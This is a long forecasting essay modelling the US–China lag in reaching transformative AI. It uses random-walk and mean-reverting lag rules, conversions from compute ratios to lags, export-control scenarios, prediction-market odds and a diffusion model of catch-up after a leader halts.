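The rule's biggest weakness is that it uses the same lag distribution for every arrival date. About a quarter of the probability in niplav's American timeline falls after 2045, and the simulation would draw the lag in those cases from the same distribution as for an arrival in 2028.

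The evidence for a particular lag is usually about the near future. The AI Futures Project estimated a lag of three to six months only through 2028, and based the figure on China's current shortage of computing power. According to *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China expects to need ten years to catch up in chip production. Until then it accepts that it may trail in computing power and therefore in models, a strategy some observers call "fast follow". If the plan works, the main reason for today's lag will be gone by 2045.

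Later arrival could also lengthen the lag. A reader of niplav's post argued that unless TAI needs about as much computing power as current models, China will run into a hardware problem that has not mattered so far and will take extra years to solve. A forecaster who takes both arguments seriously doesn't know whether to expect a longer or a shorter lag in 2045, and should be less certain about it than about the lag in 2028.

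The reader's distribution can't represent this. For 2028, it gives a 50% chance of a lag longer than a year, which is far too high for anyone who accepts the three-to-six-month range. For 2045, it gives China only a 2% chance of being more than a year ahead, and the same chance of being more than three years behind. That is a lot of confidence about the relative position of two countries almost two decades from now. Lowering the average lag to a few months and narrowing the spread would fix the 2028 forecast but make the 2045 forecast even more overconfident.

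## The view that the lag becomes harder to predict the further off the date is

A forecaster can use a wider spread of possible lags the later the leader arrives. The follower's date is still the leader's date plus a lag, and the average lag can stay the same, but the forecaster draws the lag from a narrower distribution if the leader arrives in 2028 than if it arrives in 2045.

The argument for this view is that a country's position changes slowly. Most of the chips, data centres and researchers behind next year's models already exist or are on order, so a country that is seven months behind today will probably still be behind next year. By 2045 both countries will have replaced nearly all of them, and China's chip shortage may have ended or stopped mattering. Important research ideas could also come from either country. A reader commenting on *Assessing China's importance as an AI superpower*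 notes that Kaiming He was at Microsoft Research in China when he invented ResNets in 2015. Their residual connections are now part of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

Possible political change also makes the lag harder to predict at later dates. *China-AI forecasts* argues that China is very unlikely to challenge American and allied companies seriously without major political reforms, probably including the rule of law. It also argues that such reforms are very unlikely while Xi Jinping is alive, but much more likely after his death. Xi is 73, so the argument implies a fairly confident forecast for 2028 and a much less confident one for 2045.

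The timing of such changes is hard to predict even a year or two ahead. In the AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027, the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects and made acquiring computing power a high priority by mid-2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in which the project graded its own predictions, concluded that this had probably not happened. These changes could still come next year, or they may never come.

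### A lead that moves at random

In the earliest patent-race models, no firm could pull ahead. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers studied races in which luck affects progress and the competitors respond to each other along the way. In their main model, the state of the race is a single number, the gap between the two competitors. Luck moves the gap in either direction, and each competitor can improve its odds by working harder. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder when the gap is small.

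A competitor that gets ahead by luck therefore tends to get further ahead. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) calls this "increasing dominance", in contrast to models where a slight advantage makes the opponent drop out immediately. *Racing Under Uncertainty* extends the model to competitors of unequal strength, which is closer to the case of the US and China. In some of its solutions, the follower still becomes discouraged and reduces its effort.

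*Racing with uncertainty* tested the theory in a laboratory experiment and found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close behind, and the race did not approach a monopoly as the gap widened. If seven months counts as close, there is little reason to assume that the United States will try harder just because it is ahead. A simpler model leaves out effort and lets the lag drift at random.

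### Three rules for the spread

Suppose the lag is 0.6 years now, close to Epoch AI's average of seven months, and the expected lag stays at 0.6 years at every horizon. The earlier bell-curve formula then gives the leader's chance of being first if it arrives h years from now:

P(leader first at h) = Φ(0.6 / standard deviation of the lag at h)

The table applies this to three rules for the standard deviation.

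| Rule | Standard deviation of the lag (years) | 1 year | 4 years | 9 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.5·√h | 88% | 73% | 66% | 59% |
| Unknown trend | 0.2·h | over 99% | 77% | 63% | 55% |
| Lag pulled back to 0.6 years | 0.5·√(1 − e^(−h)) | 93% | 89% | 88% | 88% |

In the random walk, the lag receives a new shock each year, with a standard deviation of half a year. The shocks are independent, so their variances add up, and after four years the standard deviation has doubled to one year. The random walk would be the right model if many unrelated events moved the lag and their effects lasted. For example, a new export rule might add three months and a Chinese breakthrough might take away four, but neither would make the next event more likely to move the lag in the same direction.

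The half-year shock size is only an illustration, and the results depend heavily on it. Halving it has the same effect on the leader's chance of being ahead as dividing the horizon by four, so the leader would still have an 88% chance at four years and a 73% chance at sixteen. With the original half-year shocks, the follower is about twice as likely to draw level at some point in the first four years (55%) as to be ahead at the end of them (27%).

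The second rule assumes that the lag changes at a steady but unknown pace. It might lengthen by 2.4 months every year, or shorten by as much. This would be right if the race depended on lasting differences, such as how fast each country's chip supply or research budget grows. A forecaster who could predict the trend would also change the average lag, as models based on computing power do. An unknown trend changes the lag little in one year, so the leader is almost certain to be first if TAI arrives by then. But the changes add up in the same direction, and after about six years the lag is less predictable than under the random walk.

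Under the third rule, the lag still receives random shocks of the same size, but it also moves back towards 0.6 years. This could happen if a follower that falls further behind has more to copy, while one that gets close has less. In general,

Var(lag at h) = σ²·(1 − e^(−2kh)) / (2k)

where σ is the standard deviation of a year's shocks before any of their effect fades, and k is the rate of the pull. Both are 0.5 here. Half of any departure from 0.6 years disappears in about 17 months, so old shocks fade as new ones arrive and the standard deviation levels off at half a year.

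The rules also make different predictions after the lag changes. Suppose it grows from 0.6 to 0.8 years over the next year. The random walk predicts that it will still be 0.8 a year later, the unknown trend predicts 1.0, and the pull predicts about 0.72. The random walk and the pull differ by only about a month, so they would be hard to tell apart with a few years of data.

A steady lag in the past doesn't guarantee that the third rule will hold for 2045 either, because whatever keeps the lag steady could stop working. If that has a 5% chance of happening each year, and each country is equally likely to be first afterwards, the leader's chance of being first is 91% at one year, 82% at four, 74% at nine and 61% at 25. A forecaster who expects a stable lag for the next few years can therefore have a forecast for the distant future that is close to the random walk's.

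The leader can keep an advantage even as the lag becomes harder to predict. In a race like Harris and Vickers's, where leads tend to grow, the average lag rises along with its spread. If the random walk also makes any lead tend to grow by 10% a year, the leader's chance of winning is 90% when the date is one year off, 77% at four years and 72% at nine, and levels off at about 70%. This version should not be taken literally for the distant future, since the standard deviation of the lag is almost 14 years after 25 years.

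Even when the forecast is near 50%, either country could win by a wide margin. Under the plain random walk, the leader's chance of arriving more than a year ahead rises from 21% at a one-year horizon to 44% at 25 years, even though its chance of arriving first falls. The follower's chance of winning by more than a year rises from almost nothing to 26%. People in 2050 would presumably know which country was ahead, perhaps by a lot, even though people today don't know which it will be.

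### Doubt about the date and doubt about the leader

niplav's original simulation also produced a wide spread of lags, but only because it drew the two dates independently. A lag that widens with the horizon can look similar in a summary of the results, but fixing the American date shows the difference.

In that simulation, the United States has a 95% chance of being first if it gets TAI in 2028, but only a 26% chance if it gets TAI in 2045. The second figure is low because the simulation still draws China's date from its full timeline, most of which falls before 2045. This treats a late American arrival as an American failure, when it more likely means that TAI was hard for everyone.

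Under all three rules, the leader's chance of still being ahead is at least 50%, however late TAI arrives. The rules make the forecaster less sure that today's leader will still be ahead, but they give no reason to expect the other country to lead. Someone who expects China to lead in 2045 needs an argument about China, such as that its chip supply will grow faster.

The random walk and independent draws also differ when a forecaster learns that the leader will get TAI in exactly four years. Under the random walk, the standard deviation of the lag is then one year, however wide the forecaster's earlier timeline was. With independent draws, the lag is still as uncertain as the follower's entire timeline.

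### Averaging over the leader's timeline

The leader's chance now depends on when it arrives, so a single overall figure has to combine the chances for all the possible dates:

P(leader first) = sum over dates of P(date)·P(leader first given that date)

The first term comes from a timeline for the leader and the second from the lag rule. A Monte Carlo simulation does the same thing by drawing a date, calculating the horizon, and drawing a lag with a spread that matches that horizon.

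Timelines changed a great deal in 2026. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In the August update, another colleague, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60% chance of reaching the same milestone by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

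A much larger change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. That milestone is roughly the point where a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

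Others expect the same milestones later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought shorter timelines were right in direction, but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Metaculus forecasters had similar views before the November news. In late October 2025, their median answer to *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) was June 2033, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045.

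The next table compares a short timeline with a later one, dividing the possible dates into four periods. The short timeline puts 50% of the probability before 2028, the midpoint of the AI Futures Project's 35–65% range for 2027. That range doesn't cover later dates, so how the other 50% is divided among them is an assumption. The later timeline puts 25% in each of the four periods marked out by Astral Codex Ten's dates. Both timelines use their source's own milestone as a stand-in for TAI. The last column uses the random walk.

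| Leader's arrival | Horizon | Short timeline | Later timeline | Leader first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 year | 50% | 25% | 88% |
| About 2030 | 4 years | 30% | 25% | 73% |
| About 2039 | 13 years | 15% | 25% | 63% |
| About 2051 | 25 years | 5% | 25% | 59% |

For the short timeline, the sum is

0.50 × 0.885 + 0.30 × 0.726 + 0.15 × 0.630 + 0.05 × 0.595 = 0.78

The later timeline gives 0.71. The same calculation for the other rules gives these results:

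| Rule for the lag | Short timeline | Later timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 78% | 71% |
| Unknown trend | 85% | 73% |
| Pulled back to 0.6 years | 91% | 90% |
| Pulled back, with a 5% yearly chance that the pull fails | 84% | 76% |
| Random walk in which leads tend to grow | 82% | 77% |

The choice of timeline makes almost no difference to who wins if the lag is stable. But if the lag becomes less predictable with time, news that TAI is coming sooner improves the odds of the country now ahead, even when the news isn't about either country in particular. In that case, the November update would have raised the forecast American chance of being first. Under the random walk, that chance is 75% if the probability of arrival in 2027 is set at 35% instead of 50%, and 81% if it is set at 65%, with the other dates scaled to match.

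Applying the rule to the median date understates the leader's chance. The later timeline has a median of 2034, eight years away, where the random walk gives the leader a 66% chance. The correct average over all the dates is 71%, because the leader's chance falls quickly in the first few years and slowly after that, so early dates raise the average more than late ones lower it. With an unknown trend the error is larger, since the median date gives 65% and the correct average is 73%.

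### Published odds on who will be first

Few forecasts give the odds that one country will beat the other, and even fewer show how those odds depend on the date. The clearest is in *Assessing China's importance as an AI superpower*, an older post whose writer was 70% confident that the United States was much more likely to create TAI before China, "especially under short(ish) timelines (next 5-15 years)". A reader objected that this mixed two forecasts and asked for one probability overall and another for TAI arriving in that period. The writer agreed that separate figures would have been clearer.

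The word "especially" suggests that the lag is harder to predict the further off the date is. But the same writer was 80% confident that the gap between the two countries would grow as the technology matured. Both can be true if the lag's spread grows faster than its average, as in the random walk where leads tend to grow.

*Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* is a question on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. If nobody has publicly revealed such a system by 2030, the question resolves to whoever has made the most progress. In November 2025, OpenAI was at 29%, Google at 24%, Anthropic at 12%, Elon Musk's companies at 10% and Meta at 6%. The American chance was therefore at least 81%, for a date no more than about four years away. The remaining 19% could include other American companies or the American government as well as Chinese companies.

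A stable lag fits that figure easily, since it gives the leader about 90%. The random walk gives the leader 73% if arrival is four years away and 88% if it is one year away, so it fits if traders expected an early arrival or thought the American lead was longer than 0.6 years. The market had only 60 traders, so it can't show which model is right.

Manifold's market *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?*, which runs until 2070, is on which country or supranational body will be the first to have AI-driven economic growth above 30% a year, measured over at least one quarter. In December 2025 the market's odds were 39% for the United States and 22% for China. These odds imply a 64% chance for the United States if one of the two is first, which is what the random walk gives at a horizon of about eleven years.

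The drop from at least 81% to 64% is consistent with a widening lag, but the second question is about economic growth rather than who builds the most capable AI. Traders also gave Singapore 6% and Switzerland 3%, presumably because a small economy can grow very quickly for a quarter. This market had just 25 traders, so it is weak evidence for any of the rules.

Another market, Manifold's *Will China or the US announce 'AGI' first?*, pays out if either country announces AGI by the end of 2030, despite its title. Its 60% price, from three traders, is therefore a forecast of the date and gives no information about which country will announce first.

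Astral Codex Ten argues that China is losing the race, so almost anything that gives it more time helps it, and it has a reason to agree to a pause. This argument is consistent with a lag that becomes shorter or less predictable over time. If a strong pull held the lag at 0.6 years, a delay that affected both countries equally would leave China about as likely to lose as before.

A better test would be two prediction markets on which country reaches AGI first, both using the same definition of AGI. One would apply only if AGI arrives before 2030, and the other only if it arrives after 2040. A forecaster who believed in the stable lag would give the United States about a 90% chance in both, while a forecaster who believed in the random walk would give it little more than 60% in the post-2040 market.

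## The view that computing power sets the lag, so the lag depends on the date

The AI Futures Project thinks a late arrival favours China, because it believes that computing power determines how far behind China is and that China's chip shortage will probably end in the 2030s. If the lag instead drifts at random, a late arrival makes the winner harder to predict but doesn't favour China.

In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%. It expected those shares to last through 2027. Epoch AI found almost the same split in May 2025. The American share is five times China's, but American companies divide their chips among many competing projects. In the forecast, China starts pooling its chips in 2026, until a single national project has 10% of the world's computing power. The leading American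 project has 15% to 20%, only 1.5 to 2 times as much, and China stays three to six months behind through 2028.

The project considers this generous to China because it also assumes the United States keeps enforcing its export controls poorly and barely pools its own chips.

Some readers thought the forecast ignored Chinese talent. China has four times America's population and produces twice as many PhDs in science and engineering. The project replied that algorithmic ideas leak too quickly for either country to build a big advantage in them, and that the United States is probably ahead in any case. It also argued that researchers need chips to test their ideas. In its model, a thousandfold increase in research talent makes progress only 25 times faster, so a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times "barely even registers".

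That last argument is weaker than it sounds. If research speed rises as a fixed power of talent, the model's figures imply a power of 0.47, so four times the talent would make progress 1.9 times as fast, which is about as large as the American advantage in chips. The reply therefore depends mostly on the leaks, and on whether China still has so many more good researchers once a forecaster counts the immigrants working in America.

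### From a compute ratio to a lag in months

A short calculation reproduces the three to six months. Suppose capability depends only on computing power, both countries use it equally well, and each country's supply multiplies by g every year. If the leader has R times as much as the follower, the follower reaches the leader's present level once its own supply has grown R-fold:

g^lag = R, so lag = ln(R) / ln(g)

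If computing power grows fourfold annually, a ratio of 1.5 between the leader's computing power and the rival's gives a lag of 0.405/1.386 = 0.29 years, or 3.5 months. A ratio of 2 gives six months, and the full national ratio of 5 gives 14 months.

The result depends on which growth rate is used. The computing power used for frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Epoch AI found growth of 4.4-fold a year for AI models generally since 2010. OpenAI's total computing power, including what it uses to serve customers, roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year.

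| Leader's advantage in computing power | Lag at 2.5-fold growth | Lag at fourfold growth | Lag at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5 months | 3.5 months | 3 months |
| 2 times | 9 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| 5 times | 21 months | 14 months | 12 months |
| 10 times | 30 months | 20 months | 17 months |

The same ratio of computing power means a longer lag when growth is slower, and growth may well slow down. Part of the fivefold figure comes from longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Without the contribution from longer runs, growth would be about 3.6-fold. The top American companies have also been expanding faster than the world's chip supply, and Epoch AI points out that this can't continue once they hold most of the chips.

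Scott Alexander estimates in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that a tenfold advantage in computing power amounts to a lead of one to two years. The formula gives a lag within that range, 17 to 20 months at recent growth rates. Alexander estimates a longer lag than the AI Futures Project does, mainly because his tenfold figure compares whole countries instead of single projects.

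The formula can also be used to compare very different policies by how much they shorten the American lead. Alexander expects safety rules to add 1–2% to the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8. At fourfold growth, that would shorten the lead by five days. Alexander also cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that selling advanced chips to China would cut the American advantage to about twofold, which would shorten the lead by 14 months. The projection covers only the computing power that each country adds in 2026, so the full effect would take longer to appear.

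### Whole countries or single projects

More recent data make this distinction look even more important. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. If computing power grows fourfold a year, that roughly sevenfold gap equals a lag of about 17 months.

Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That puts the total at about 2 million, while OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million. If China pooled two-thirds of its chips, as the AI Futures Project assumed, OpenAI would have only 1.3 times as much computing power as the pool, and the lag would be about two and a half months. If the best Chinese developer had a tenth of the country's chips, the lag would be about 19 months.

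An American company could pool its chips too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google owns the equivalent of 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total, but Google's AI laboratory was using only about 1.6 million at the end of 2025. If Google gave the laboratory all its chips, China would lag the laboratory by close to a year even if it pooled its own chips.

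China probably hasn't pooled its chips, so the formula suggests a lag of well over a year. But Epoch AI's average lag of seven months corresponds to a computing advantage of only 2.2 times. Either computing power matters less than the formula assumes, or Chinese developers are getting a lot of help from chips abroad and from American models.

### How the lag changes with the date

The AI Futures Project expects the lead to depend on how well the United States enforces its export controls. With mediocre enforcement, China could make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s, and a slight American lead in 2027 would shrink to almost nothing by 2030. Strong enforcement that also covers chipmaking equipment could delay China's self-sufficiency in chips until the late 2030s. The United States would then have a strong lead in 2027 and keep it to 2035 and beyond.

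Suppose that under weak controls America's advantage in computing power falls from twofold in 2027 to nothing in 2030, while its own computing power grows fourfold a year. China's must then grow fivefold a year. When the growth rates differ, the formula uses the follower's rate, because the follower is the one catching up. Under strong controls, suppose America keeps a fivefold advantage. The table holds the lag's standard deviation at half a year for every date, to exclude the separate effect of the lag becoming less predictable.

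| American arrival | Mean lag, weak controls | US first | Mean lag, strong controls | US first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5 months | 80% | 14 months | 99% |
| 2028 | 3 months | 72% | 14 months | 99% |
| 2029 | 2 months | 61% | 14 months | 99% |
| 2030 | 0 | 50% | 14 months | 99% |
| 2033 | −5 months | 20% | 14 months | 99% |

A longer timeline therefore shifts the advantage from the United States to China, unless the controls hold. If we apply the weak-controls column to the two timelines from the last section, and assume that China's advantage stops growing after 2033, the United States has a 59% chance of being first on the short timeline and a 42% chance on the later one.

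Under weak controls, technical difficulty that delays American TAI by a year delays Chinese TAI by only about ten months. A discovery that TAI is harder to build than expected would therefore help China by shortening its lag.

Energy is another reason to think the lag depends on the date. The AI Futures Project accepts that China has a big advantage in electricity, but thinks it matters little while chips are the scarcer input. The advantage could matter a lot by the 2030s.

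### The argument that time favours America

Nathan Barnard's *China-AI forecasts* reaches the opposite conclusion about long timelines, arguing that China's institutions will hold the country back. Barnard starts with a base rate. In the last 70 years, only South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong have gone from low to high income without relying on oil. Of 53 rich countries and territories that are neither oil states nor microstates, all but two are democracies.

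Barnard argues that a country can reach middle income by building infrastructure and copying existing technology, but then needs new firms that work at the frontier. The Chinese government hinders these firms when it keeps inefficient state companies running to prevent unrest, or punishes business leaders who become too powerful. Barnard admits that cause and effect are hard to establish here, and puts more weight on the base rates.

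A reader replied that the national average is misleading. China's technology industry is concentrated in coastal provinces with about 480 million people, where incomes are already close to those of the poorer rich countries. The post was also written when the best Chinese model fell short of GPT-4. Chinese developers have since come within months of the frontier without the reforms that Barnard thought they would need.

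The institutional argument looks stronger for chips, because Chinese manufacturers are still well behind after years of heavy state spending. But export controls would produce the same result, so the gap doesn't show that institutions are the cause.

Another reader argued that Barnard's view implies the lag depends on when AGI arrives. If AGI is two decades away, bad institutions are a strong reason to expect China to stay behind. If an American company builds it in 2026, China should have it within a year or so, because it could learn the method and use all its chips for one training run. This reader and the AI Futures Project both expect a fairly short lag in the near future, but disagree about whether the lag will grow or shrink after that.

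Small differences in growth can determine whether China's lag grows or disappears. Suppose the US has twice China's computing power in 2027 and American computing power grows fourfold a year. If China's grows 3.5-fold a year, its lag rises from just under 7 months in 2027 to 13 months by 2032. If China's grows fivefold a year, as under weak controls, China would already be ahead by 2032.

### Chinese chips at the end of 2026

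Current forecasts of chip production suggest that China is unlikely to catch up by 2030 with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, which together would have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. About a third of them depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, and Huawei's stockpile is running out. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output would be around 1% of Nvidia's in 2028.

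Epoch AI calculates that even if Chinese memory production grows 18-fold by the end of 2030, Huawei would make only about a seventh as much computing power that year as Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. It also expects Huawei's individual chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Epoch AI's earlier *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the gap between the best chips had narrowed from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold, but Epoch AI now expects that gap to reach 17.5-fold in 2027.

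The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly puts Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, under production assumptions it calls very aggressive. If these forecasts are right, the American lead could still vanish by 2030, but China would need a lot of foreign chips. According to TrendForce, the council estimated that three million Nvidia H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce itself in a year until at least 2028 or 2029.

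Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced new limits on this, which took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides companies headquartered in China with more than the computing power of roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

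The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would fall another six months behind every year. It would fall behind more slowly if it used the extra time to make bigger improvements.

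Moonshot's figure is a prediction about a rule that had been in force for a week. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, has missed its November target for a new flagship model, but one source blamed this partly on American companies' defences against distillation and thought the chip rule could push the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also treats the two measures together, so it will be hard to separate their effects.

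Anthropic thinks China stays close because of these routes. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argues that the United States might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing them. At fourfold annual growth, that lead requires 4 to 16 times China's computing power. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give America about 11 times China's computing power, which converts to a lead of 21 months. But if China pooled two-thirds of its chips and the leading American project had only 15–20% of the world's chips, the lead would be about 10 to 13 months, at the bottom of Anthropic's range or just below it.

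### Who gains from which estimate

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it benefits if policymakers believe that stricter controls would produce a long lead. Nvidia has the opposite interest. Alexander reports that it constantly lobbies for permission to sell advanced chips to China and describes those chips as second-rate and unlikely to affect the balance. Chinese officials also have a reason to call the controls useless, since they want Washington to drop them.

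Executives at Chinese AI companies say the shortage is severe. Their claim is more persuasive because it contradicts the official line, although they also want permission to buy more American chips, which gives them a reason to exaggerate.

Neither Alexander nor the AI Futures Project sells chips or models. Alexander does support AI safety rules, which are easier to defend if America has a year or two to spare. The AI Futures Project would prefer both countries to stop racing, but it also calls for tougher enforcement, which its forecast supports.

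The new rule should provide some evidence that doesn't come from any of them. The 90 days run out in mid-February 2027. If computing power sets the lag and the government enforces the rule, Chinese developers that rely on rented chips should fall further behind during the rest of that year.

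## The view that the leader's progress pulls the follower forward

Chinese developers are closer behind than you would expect from their computing power, perhaps because they learn a great deal from American work. If so, the leader's arrival date helps cause the follower's as well as predict it, because a faster leader gives the follower more to copy.

Gan's model works this way. In its simplest form, the follower's speed, in units of capability per month, is

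Follower's speed = a + δ·G

Here a is the follower's progress from its own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If δ is 10%, the follower gains a tenth of the gap every month without discovering anything itself. Diffusion stops if the follower takes the lead, because it then has nobody to copy.

In the full model, *a* rises over time as the follower gets more chips and its AI becomes better at AI research. Keeping *a* constant makes the algebra much easier, and most of the conclusions still hold.

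### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Suppose the leader halts when the gap is G0. The gap then shrinks at the follower's speed:

dG/dt = −a − δG

Own research closes a fixed amount each month, while diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever is left. The solution is

G(t) = (G0 + a/δ)·e^(−δt) − a/δ

Let u be δG0/a, the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. Setting the gap to zero gives the catch-up time:

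T* = ln(1 + u) / δ

If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, both countries were moving at a + δG0, so the lag was G0/(a + δG0). Dividing the catch-up time by the lag leaves a formula that depends only on u:

T* / lag = (1 + u)·ln(1 + u) / u

Without diffusion, u is zero and the ratio is 1, so a follower six months behind catches up in six months. The ratio rises as the follower depends more on copying. The next table shows what happens after a halt when the follower is six months behind and takes twelve months to catch up.

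| Months since the halt | Share of the gap left | Follower's speed, relative to the start | Share of that speed from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 59% | 67% | 70% |
| 6 | 31% | 45% | 55% |
| 9 | 12% | 30% | 33% |
| 12 | 0% | 20% | 0% |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first half of the year. Closing the rest takes another six months, because by then the follower has little left to copy and must rely mostly on its own research.

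Gan also works backwards from a given lag and catch-up time. The ratio formula determines u, and diffusion's share of the follower's progress is u/(1 + u). The results below assume a catch-up time of 12 months.

| Lag | Catch-up time divided by lag | u | Diffusion's share of progress | Share of the gap diffusion closes per month | Catch-up time without diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 15.8 | 94% | 24% | 67 months |
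| 6 months | 2.0 | 3.9 | 80% | 13% | 30 months |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% | 7% | 19 months |

The follower with the shortest lag depends most on the leader. All three followers need a year to catch up with a halted leader, so the one that was only four months behind must slow down the most after the halt. More of its earlier speed must therefore have come from copying.

### Where the 80% comes from

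Both inputs are the AI Futures Project's estimates from August 2026. They are informed judgments, and the project gives no calculation for either. The catch-up time also assumes an American halt, which has never happened.

The project expected a year because it already believed that much of China's progress comes from American work. Gan's formula converts that year into the 80%, so the figure mostly restates the project's belief in different units. It is useful for showing what the belief implies, but it isn't separate evidence for it.

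Diffusion's share is also very sensitive to the judgments. If "roughly a year" means 9 to 15 months and the lag is 4 to 8 months, the share could be anywhere from 21% to 97%.

### Why the lag stops growing

Now suppose the leader keeps moving at a constant speed, ν. The gap grows by ν each month and shrinks by the follower's progress:

dG/dt = ν − a − δG

A wider gap gives the follower more to copy, so it speeds up until it matches the leader. The gap then settles at

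Resting gap = (ν − a) / δ

The table shows the gap, relative to its starting size, at which the race settles if the leader changes speed. The race starts with a lag of six months and a catch-up time of twelve months.

| Leader's new speed | Resting gap | Lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 2.3 | 6.8 months | 17 months |
| Unchanged | 1 | 6 months | 12 months |
| Halved | 0.37 | 4.5 months | 6.8 months |
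| Cut to 30% | 0.12 | 2.4 months | 2.9 months |
| Cut to 10% | None | The follower takes the lead after 16 months | None |

Doubling the leader's speed more than doubles the gap but adds less than a month to the lag. The steady-state lag is (1 − a/ν)/δ, so it stays below 1/δ, or about seven and a half months here, however fast the leader moves.

This pull could explain the stable lag that an earlier rule assumed. Half of any departure from the average lag disappears in about five months here, compared with 17 months under that rule. With the same random shocks of half a year, the standard deviation of the lag would level off at 0.28 years, and a leader six months ahead would have about a 96% chance of being first even at a distant date. The 96% is slightly too high because the pull is weaker once the follower is in front.

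A lasting change in δ, by contrast, moves the resting gap itself. If American companies halved diffusion by guarding their models better, the lag would eventually double to 12 months, the bottom of the 12-to-24-month range that Anthropic thinks possible. But only half of the change would appear in the first ten months, so an observer could easily conclude too early that the defences had failed.

### When a slower leader loses

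A leader that slows down keeps its lead as long as ν is at least a, meaning that it moves at least as fast as the follower could on its own research. If it moves more slowly and both countries continue, the follower eventually takes the lead. With a six-month lag, the leader can cut its speed to a fifth and stay ahead, but its lead may be very small, leaving little time to react if the follower sped up.

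In the full model, a leader at full speed uses half its computing power to make its models more capable, but it needs to use only 0.86% to avoid losing its lead. When the two countries have equal capability on the same date, the follower's own research runs at 13.1% of the leader's full speed. Speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the minimum share is 0.5 × 0.131², or 0.86%. If the leader uses only 0.5% of its computing power on capability and a quarter on safety research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

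The follower can take the lead and still finish second, so a forecaster can't pick the winner just from who is ahead partway through. In one of Gan's examples, the leader halts for 36 months while the follower keeps working. The follower passes it after 12 months and is still ahead in month 30, but once ahead it has only its own slow research to rely on. The leader restarts with three years of accumulated chips and reaches the end of the scale first, in month 39.6.

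### A steady lag when progress accelerates

A leader at full speed spends about 15 of its 18 months on the first half of Gan's capability scale and 3 on the second. A follower three months behind when the leader reaches the top would be only halfway up the scale.

The next table comes from running Gan's full equations forward with the paper's fitted values and both countries going at full speed. With these values, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap per month and initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress. The follower's capability starts below zero because zero is the point at which a country can automate machine-learning engineering, and the follower can't do that yet.

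| Month | Leader | Follower | Gap | Time since the leader was at the follower's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 6.0 months |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 5.9 months |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 5.8 months |
| 14 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 5.5 months |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 4.9 months |

The capability gap grows elevenfold, even though the follower's lag in months slowly shrinks. For a government worried about what its rival's AI can do on a given day, the capability gap is the relevant measure.

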